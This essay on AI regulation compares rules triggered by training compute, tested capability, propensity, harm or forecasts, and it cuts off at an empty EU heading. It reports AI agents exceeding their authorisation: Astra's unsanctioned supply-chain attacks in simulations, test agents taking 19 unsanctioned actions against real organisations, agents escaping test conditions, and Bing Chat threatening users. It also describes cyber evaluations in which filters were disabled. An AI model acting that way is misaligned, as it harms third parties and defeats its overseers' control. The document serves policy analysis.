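# Regulating AI by what systems do now or by what they might do: capability evaluation in liability and oversight rules

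## What an AI rule can be attached to

AI laws differ in what triggers them. Some apply to any company that trains a sufficiently large model. Others could apply only when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, or only after someone has suffered damage. A legislature can also act on a prediction about models that don't exist yet. The choice of trigger determines which companies have duties, when those duties begin, and what a regulator or court has to establish before it can act. This choice is hardest for frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), because the same model can write software, summarise medical research and help someone break into a computer network.

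GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI developed in 2026, can work as a coding agent, like other recent models. With suitable tools, it reads, writes and runs programs largely on its own. An agent that is good at repairing software also tends to be good at finding flaws in it, and people can use a newly found flaw to fix the software or to break into it. A lawmaker who wanted to regulate Astra could attach a rule to its training inputs, its measured capability, its propensities, the harm it has caused, or forecasts about its successors.

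### Five things a rule can refer to

Training inputs are the computation, data and money that go into a model. They are easy to check because the developer knows them before anyone has used the model. Computation is also a rough proxy for ability. In 2024 the British government's testing body, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), said it used computation this way to choose which systems to test, but acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems. The amount of computation used to train Astra would give no direct information about software flaws.

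A capability is what an AI system can do with good prompts, suitable tools and a fair number of attempts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Evidence of capability comes from tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on challenges that involve real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the "hard" challenges, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "elite" class, the next level up.

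Propensity is what a system tends to do in ordinary use, regardless of what it is able to do. In September 2026 AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with a software component that other people install. Two agents equally skilled at finding flaws could differ widely in how often they carry out such attacks without permission.

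*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capability and propensity mathematically. A standard model of testing gives the probability of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is how steeply success rises with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Under this model, more ability always means a better chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the propensity lies within a band. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, at $15, but a model with too much or too little aversion to risk will not choose it. In experiments on six families of language models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour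 better than either did alone. A rule can therefore limit a capability with a single threshold, but may need both a floor and a ceiling for a propensity. For example, a rule might require a coding agent to ask permission often enough to avoid attacking the wrong network, but not before every command, because it would then get little done.

A rule can be attached to observed harm, meaning damage that has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. But a rule based on harm needs a specific incident and a link from that incident to a particular system. While Astra was awaiting release, OpenAI stated that the model had played no part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI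 models. At that point a rule based on harm would not have applied to Astra, however well it did in tests.

Forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimates the longest tasks that models can complete on their own with 80% reliability. The institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier estimate implies nearly a threefold increase in a year and the later one nearly a sixfold increase, so a legislature that relied on the first would have prepared for much weaker agents than one that relied on the second.

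### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether, and how reliably, a system can perform a task. AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example.

Testers begin by identifying who might misuse the system and what they might use it to do. AISI advised in 2024 that test questions should be relevant to a risk model and written from the perspective of the user of interest. In the Mythos case, the threat was an attacker who had access to a company's network and wanted control of all of it.

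The testers then need a task that can stand in for the threat. Many cyber tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Each exercise covers one skill in isolation, so AISI also used a simulated company network named "The Last Ones" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A successful attack on the network takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover.

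Before and during the test, testers try to draw out a system's best performance with better prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts. This is called elicitation, and its purpose, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. The testers explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit.

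Testers may also switch off safeguards, the measures that stop people from using a capability harmfully, such as refusal training, filters or restricted access. OpenAI has described a later test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which AISI disabled the model's cyber filters to measure its underlying capability. The result of such a test applies to a version of the model that ordinary customers may never be able to use, so anyone who cites it in a legal argument has to say which version was tested.

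A single attempt proves little because a language model's output varies from run to run. AISI made ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of them and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts is still a small sample, and by the usual statistical formula, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

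A score means little without a baseline. The baseline can be human performance (AISI estimated that a human would need about 20 hours for the same attack), an earlier model, or an existing hacking tool. For some threats, it is more useful to compare groups of people and measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. In an uplift study, one group works with the model and another with, for example, only an internet connection. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

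The last step, inferring a capability from the score, matters most to lawyers. The score is three complete attacks in ten attempts, on one simulated network and within one budget. Jo and Wilson argued in *Position* (2025) that benchmark results look like direct measurements but depend on a theory of what it means to be capable. In their account, an observed score is the sum of the underlying ability, the effects of wording, settings and context, and random error. Repeating the same test many times averages out the random error but leaves the other effects in place.

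AISI judged Mythos Preview at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once it had access to the network. The institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation built around the computers that control industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its skill with industrial systems remained unknown. Carro and colleagues separate competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. Success on a sound test is evidence of competence, but a model may fail for reasons other than a lack of competence.

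*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of how someone interprets or uses a score, so a test can be valid for one legal purpose and invalid for another. The Mythos result is decent support for a warning to small firms with poor security, but it would have been weak support for a finding that the model endangered a well-guarded bank.

### Where test results enter the law

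Evidence about capability can enter a legal rule at three places: whom the rule covers, what they must do, and who pays after harm.

Under most current laws, coverage depends on training inputs. California's frontier AI law of 2025, S.B. 53, applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, if the developer's yearly revenue is at least $500 million. The Washington research institute CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations but also lets the European AI Office designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. A test result could therefore bring in a model that falls below the compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which the duties apply.

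There is more agreement on duties. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four requirements in all of them: developers write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's risks and take measures against them. A test result can be part of that assessment, and it can also trigger a further duty if it shows that the model has crossed a capability threshold, which is defined by a demonstrated ability.

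OpenAI has such a threshold in its own safety policy. It rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI could not rule out that level from early results for Astra, so it expanded the testing of its safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof. Anyone drafting a similar threshold into law has to decide whether it applies only when a model is proven to have reached it, or whenever that can't be ruled out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a public version, in which regulators would require a review whenever measured uplift exceeded a set value.

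Test results can also matter after harm, when a court decides who pays. Suppose criminals use a coding agent to rob a bank's customers, and the bank sues the developer. The bank could cite a pre-release test as evidence that the developer could have foreseen the attack. The developer could cite the same test to show that it had looked for the danger and added safeguards. How much either argument counts depends on whether the law requires proof of carelessness (negligence) or makes the developer pay regardless of care (strict liability).

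Coverage and duties are mostly matters for pre-release oversight, which can begin before anyone is hurt. A regulator with the necessary powers can require tests, demand stronger safeguards or delay a launch because of a risk. Every developer the rule covers bears the cost of complying, including those whose models would never have hurt anyone. Liability leaves the release decision to the developer and imposes damages if harm follows. It compensates injured people and gives companies a reason to be careful, but it requires an injury, a claimant and a defendant who can pay.

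An incident from July 2026 falls between the two. AISI had connected several AI agents to the live internet for a cyber test, and they went beyond their assignment. In its technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts, some of them against real people and organisations. These actions failed and, as far as AISI knows, harmed nobody. A court would have had no loss to compensate, but an overseer would have had much to investigate, including the instructions. According to OpenAI's account, the testers had not told the agents explicitly what they could and could not do with open internet access.

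*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined existing law outside the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. It found that prohibitions address what a person or company does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so enforcement generally has to wait for harm. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

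### The dilemma and four answers to it

Lawmakers who act early may target the wrong thing and entrench a rule that does not work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may be too late to prevent the damage. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

The evidence-first view is that burdensome rules should wait until someone has demonstrated a dangerous capability or an actual harm. The anticipatory view is that rules must cover capabilities that no test has yet shown, because the evidence can arrive too late to be useful. Supporters of conditional rules would write the duties in advance and have them take effect only when a stated capability or harm appears. The liability-first view is that courts should play the main role, by awarding damages after harm occurs.

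## The case for waiting for demonstrated capability or harm

Supporters of the evidence-first view hold that the more a rule costs and the harder it is to undo, the better the evidence for it should be. Seventeen researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, made this case in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The paper appeared in September, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign a bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a legislature acting without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

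The researchers did not define "highly committal" or "high". "Highly committal" presumably covers licences and bans on release, but it can't cover every legal duty, because the same statement supports transparency requirements for advanced models and suggests a registry of capable ones. The researchers also criticized the training-computation thresholds in the US executive order on AI then in force and in the European Union's AI Act, because they saw no solid evidence for the numbers.

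In 2025, the same seventeen people and three new co-authors considered what should count as evidence in AI policy. They noted that health policy relies mainly on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theoretical work such as macroeconomic forecasts. AI policy has not settled on either practice. They treated scams, biased decisions and privacy violations as harms that AI already causes, and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks with partial evidence. They also warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. If AI policy used the same standard as economic policy, a well-tested trend in capability could count as evidence before anyone was hurt, so people who favour waiting for demonstrated capability or harm need not reject all forecasts.

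### Marginal risk

Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. Suppose a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner instructions that are available in any library. The chatbot has added little to the danger, and a rule that blocked the chatbot's answer would leave most of the danger in place. Uplift studies measure part of the marginal risk, which also depends on how many people would try to cause harm and what else stands in their way.

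The idea reached a wider audience through Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Fortune (2024) described him as a particularly forceful opponent of the California bill. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that lawmakers should leave the existing rules for computer systems alone until they understand what AI adds to the risks. He gives the example of the early internet, where worms (programs that spread from machine to machine) were a new kind of threat and required new defences. Unless AI brings a comparable change in risk, he expects new rules to fail, as earlier attempts to put "backdoors" into phones and encryption did.

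Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, whereas they count any additional risk. An AI system that made an old type of fraud a hundred times cheaper would clearly add risk by their definition, but might not create a new class of risk, as Casado's requires. A legislator who adopts "marginal risk" as a test therefore has to say which definition applies. The baseline also matters, because if testers compare each new model with the one before it, every increase can look small even when the total over several years is large.

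### Why probabilities of catastrophe make weak grounds for law

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed argument against regulating on forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines the ways a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but extinction by AI has no comparable record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using a physical model and data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and government. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among experienced general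 forecasters was 0.38%.

Someone with an excellent forecasting record on other questions could still greatly exaggerate the probability of very unlikely disasters, as Narayanan and Kapoor showed with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does the same but never reports a probability below a floor of ε, here 1%. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events below the floor, and only slightly there. F's average advantage is about ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule and about ε³ under the Brier score, which is based on squared error. The variance of either score is about 0.1. Telling F from G takes enough forecasts, N, for the standard error, √(0.1/N), to be well below F's advantage, so N grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. With a 1% floor, that means roughly a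 hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An obvious reply is that someone who calls the probability of catastrophe unknowable cannot also say it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a principle about legitimate government, and someone who thinks the state's first duty is to prevent mass death could reject it without being wrong about the probability.

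The argument is also narrower than its title may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of capability milestones, which occur often enough to test a forecaster's skill, if the milestone is clearly defined and has a known connection to the real world. For example, AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing can be checked within months.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the pair turned from criticism to policy. They recommended resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, and favoured measures that help whether or not AI proves catastrophic. In computer security, that means finding and repairing flaws faster. They opposed limiting who can obtain powerful models unless the balance between attack and defence changed, partly because automated searches for software flaws had tended to help defenders more than attackers.

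By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were less sure of that balance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they conceded that AI might upset it, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they still required strong justification for "extraordinary" intervention, which they identified by three features: it acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

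One of their reasons was that defenders had already coped with a similar shock. Fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks, are freely available and have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. This marginal-risk argument uses a well-chosen baseline, but it covers only the discovery of flaws. In AISI's test, Claude Mythos Preview went on to take over the whole simulated network, which fuzzers don't do.

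### The veto of SB 1047

California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of large models and the companies supplying them with computing power to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's trigger, asking whether a rule should depend on the cost and computation behind a model or on the system's actual risks. Because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also thought it covered too much, since it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. Both objections can hold, since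 a poor proxy for risk can miss dangerous models and catch harmless uses.

Newsom agreed with Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, and said that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days. But he first wanted an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he recruited Li and other researchers and industry leaders to help with it. Li was not a neutral choice, since she had opposed the bill and her own AI start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune's report on the veto (2024).

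S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still has a compute threshold. His objection to such thresholds evidently mattered less once they carried lighter duties.

### Testing the premises

A general policy of waiting depends on four claims:

1. Forecasts of harm from AI have been poor.
2. Premature rules are costly and hard to repeal.
3. Existing law covers most of the harm that AI does now.
4. Evidence of new dangers will arrive in time for lawmakers to use it.

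Casado's evidence of poor forecasting is that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He adds that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) did not swing the 2024 US presidential election. Narayanan and Kapoor studied 78 election deepfakes and likewise concluded that political misinformation was not an AI problem. But these examples don't show how accurate forecasts have been overall, because they leave out the warnings that proved right. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* reported that in 2024 dozens of researchers at leading AI companies warned that the most powerful models might "soon pose severe risks", including cyberattacks and wider access to biological weapons. The cyber part of that warning looked sound within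 two years, when AISI tested Mythos Preview. AISI's own estimates of how fast cyber capability would grow had been too low. The claim of poor forecasting therefore no longer holds for cyber capability, though it is as strong for extinction as it was in 2024.

The policy writer Dean Ball explained the worry about premature rules in *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025). He wrote that regulation is path dependent because each law fixes assumptions that particular people made at a particular time. He thought SB 1047's compute thresholds were out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. In October 2026, the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked a draft federal bill on similar grounds. The bill treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems, and Sacks predicted that this threshold would eventually cover start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big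 Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The historical evidence for this premise is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed those restrictions, so a bad rule can be undone, but only after it has done harm for years. Macgillivray (2024), in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy*, offers fuel efficiency standards as a counterexample. Congress set targets in 1975 without knowing whether carmakers could meet them, and real-world fuel economy had almost doubled by 2022. But the standards stagnated from 1985 to 2011, the kind of inertia Ball fears. These examples don't show how much of a burden an AI safety law would be, and events in 2026 did little to settle that question. An expiry date, or a threshold that a regulator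 can revise, would reduce the risk of a bad rule staying in place.

The claim about existing law is strongest for familiar wrongs such as fraud, which is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. In the podcast *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* (Perault, Ramaswamy and Casado, 2026), a16z argued that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should continue to apply, and that lawmakers should add new rules only where these fall short. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that US regulators were applying existing rules to automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing years before ChatGPT. But Newsom's dozen bills suggest that existing law had gaps even for present harms.

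Autonomous agents opened another gap in the law in 2026. By September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported agents escaping their test conditions, according to The Indian Express' *AI’s dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?* (2026). Criminal law can punish a person who uses an agent to break into a computer, but it fits poorly when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to.

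The case for waiting assumes that evidence will arrive in time. Events in 2026 tested this premise more directly than the others, and Mythos Preview at first seems to support it. Testers measured the capability before the model's general release, and defenders used the model too. Pradhan (2026) cites 271 flaws that Mozilla found and fixed with it in the Firefox browser. Sceptics also had reason to ask for proof. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported in 2026 that VulnCheck could at first tie only one published vulnerability record to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to the model. But the low count was weak evidence against the model's abilities so early on, because researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw until it is fixed.

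The evidence left little time to act. Defenders have traditionally had time to repair a flaw between its discovery and the first working attack, and Pradhan argues that Mythos removes most of that time. The same newsletter relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had reached the model through a contractor. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. California took a year after the veto to enact S.B. 53. A legislature that starts drafting only when a test reveals a dangerous capability may therefore finish after the capability has become widely available.

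Ball's change of mind followed a similar timetable. He had opposed SB 1047 because models could not yet reason well enough to worry him, and had publicly committed to reconsider if they could. OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and within weeks Ball concluded that it was the breakthrough he had described. A year later he supported S.B. 53. He changed his position as an honest supporter of the evidence-first view should, but the law still came a year after the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues propose shortening that delay by agreeing in advance which responses fit which conditions.

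Some supporters think none of this affects their conclusion. The economics writer Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* that Mythos had changed the political debate but not the right answer. That position is defensible if the answer is resilience, because faster repairs help regardless of the forecasts. It is harder to defend if the answer is to impose no new duties until somebody is hurt.

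### Who holds the evidence

Waiting for evidence favours AI companies because they control much of it. They run many of the tests, keep the records of how people use their models, and often learn of failures first. When Google announced in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system for about $900, it did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. Bommasani, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the claim. Evidence of harm can be as hard to check. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and suggested that unclear reporting rules might be part of the reason. If regulators must show harm before they can act, companies benefit when incidents stay private.

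Academic supporters of this view respond that the law should require the production of evidence. Bommasani and colleagues proposed an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of misuse after release, with a settled rule about who receives the warnings. Their 2025 proposals added public disclosure of safety practices and test results, and legal protection for outside researchers, whose work requires trying to defeat safeguards, which many companies' terms of service forbid. Narayanan and Kapoor call measures of this kind "evidence-seeking policies" and add protection for whistleblowers.

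These duties are themselves new regulation, imposed before anyone has proved the harm they are meant to reveal. The academics accept this because disclosure is far less burdensome than a ban and is useful even if the danger turns out to be small. In his essay, Casado calls for thorough research on marginal risk but doesn't propose requiring companies to supply the data for it, so his version has no comparable answer to the objection.

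Some states have begun to impose such duties. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had not yet seen concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers, although people on both sides of the wider dispute support all three.

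## The case for rules that anticipate capabilities not yet shown

People who want to wait for evidence before regulating AI and people who want to act before it arrives both tend to support making AI companies disclose more. Those who would wait see missing evidence as a reason to hold back, but those who would act early think it can be a reason to legislate, because some evidence will never appear unless the law requires it and some will appear only after the damage is done.

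Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made this argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, partly in reply to Bommasani and colleagues, Casado and Newsom. They claim that a very high standard of proof leads policymakers to systematically neglect risks that are hard to study, whether or not those risks are real.

### What a high standard of proof leaves out

Companies choose what to reveal about their systems. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers learned little that would help with more capable systems. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly see whether a chatbot insults a particular group, and a developer can train it not to. Models trained this way still show subtler biases in the associations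 they make, and a regulator who tested only for insults would think the bias was gone.

Harms without precedent are the hardest case. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues note that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes in nine attempts are weak evidence of safety, because by the usual 95% standard they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

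The argument for anticipatory rules draws partly on past cases of deliberate delay, in which industry interests promoted biased science and insisted that there was not enough evidence to act on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer or climate change. Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations that are hard to match to their sources, which are a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. They also report that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 statement on evidence-based policy had industry ties that the statement did not disclose.

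The tobacco and AI cases differ despite the similar wording. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were denying it. Nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control over AI, so tobacco is a better precedent for heeding evidence than for acting ahead of it. The ozone layer is a closer match because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. But neither a list of warnings that proved right nor Casado's list of warnings that proved wrong shows how often such warnings are right.

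Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because models can gain new abilities within months, while good evidence about the resulting risks takes longer to gather. The dilemma would exist even if everyone acted in good faith, but it doesn't show that acting early is better than waiting.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) eased the dilemma by widening what counts as evidence. It came from the working group that Newsom recruited when he vetoed SB 1047 and that Fei-Fei Li helped lead. The group argued that policymakers can rely on modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as well as on observed harm. It gave the example that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. AISI's test on a simulated company network is evidence of this kind, though the value of any simulation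 depends on its assumptions.

### Disclosure before restriction

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They concede that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because these help produce the missing understanding.

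"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 "evidence-seeking" goals, all of them process rules that don't depend on a particular theory of what will go wrong. For example, developers would have to register frontier systems with the government, including systems they never release. Independent assessors would examine the risks and report what access and methods they had. Courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would make it harder to gain an advantage by writing little down. Companies now have a reason not to record hazards, because lawyers commonly warn that an engineer's email about one can help the other side in a lawsuit.

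By a February 2025 count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, while the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions examined let courts make the comparison. State laws in California, New York and Illinois have since covered some of the goals the United States had not adopted.

This modest form of anticipation justifies making developers look for dangers that nobody has yet seen, but a ban or a licensing requirement needs a further argument, such as that the harm would be irreversible.

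### Training compute as a first filter

Before anyone knows which models are dangerous, lawmakers have to decide who must register or test them. They have mostly chosen the companies whose models exceed a compute threshold.

The figures 10^25 and 10^26 are the total arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 chips running for a year, and 10^26 would take about 10,000. In practice, chips run below their top speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates rest on optimistic assumptions and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

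A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance but cannot test its capabilities until the model exists. For most language models, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 comes from using about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to learn from the error. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 operations. Developers can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and expected efficiency. Companies have to make such estimates anyway to plan a training run.

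More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Because each of these links is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want to use it only as an initial filter. Crossing a compute threshold should trigger duties such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions could apply from the start if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

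Compute suits this role for two other reasons. First, a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. Second, a developer who uses less compute will generally get a weaker model, while one who wants to stay below a benchmark score may be able to lower the score without making the model much less capable. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter. It requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, before anyone has shown that a particular platform is harmful.

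The US executive order of October 2023 worked similarly. Companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Newsom had wanted regulators to look at a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published the month after his veto, replied that identifying those risks requires slow, expensive tests. Without a compute threshold to filter out low-risk models, developers would have to test every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Large companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. If tests find nothing dangerous in one generation of models, the regulator can also raise the threshold to the next generation.

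### What training compute misses

A training-compute threshold works only if dangerous capabilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Better algorithms weaken that connection because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Over time, more capable models can therefore stay below a fixed threshold.

Gains from later stages of training may be a bigger problem, according to writers from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of the training compute. Later stages can now add a lot of capability with little compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while o1 scored 77%. The writers' best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with additional training in reasoning, which took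 less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. OpenAI has not published the details, and o1 also used more computation on each answer. But if the guess is right, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could make a similar gain and stay below the Act's threshold of 10^25.

Developers can also train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors say that policies typically count only the student's training, although much of what the student learns comes from the teacher's training.

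Other gains come at deployment. Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model a far better programmer without more training by connecting it to tools and databases. This matters especially for cyber risk. Mythos Preview needed network access to take over AISI's simulated network, and that access added nothing to its training compute.

These objections weaken the case for using compute to measure capability more than the case for using it as a filter. Epoch AI and its co-authors still expect the most advanced capabilities to appear among the models with the most compute, and they think compute could help identify models that deserve scrutiny. But a regulator can't conclude that a model is safe just because it falls below a compute threshold.

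The objections have also changed how experts want to count training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1%. A year later Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) for the European Commission's research centre. It noted that DeepSeek had devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to later training, and recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

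### How the EU classifies models

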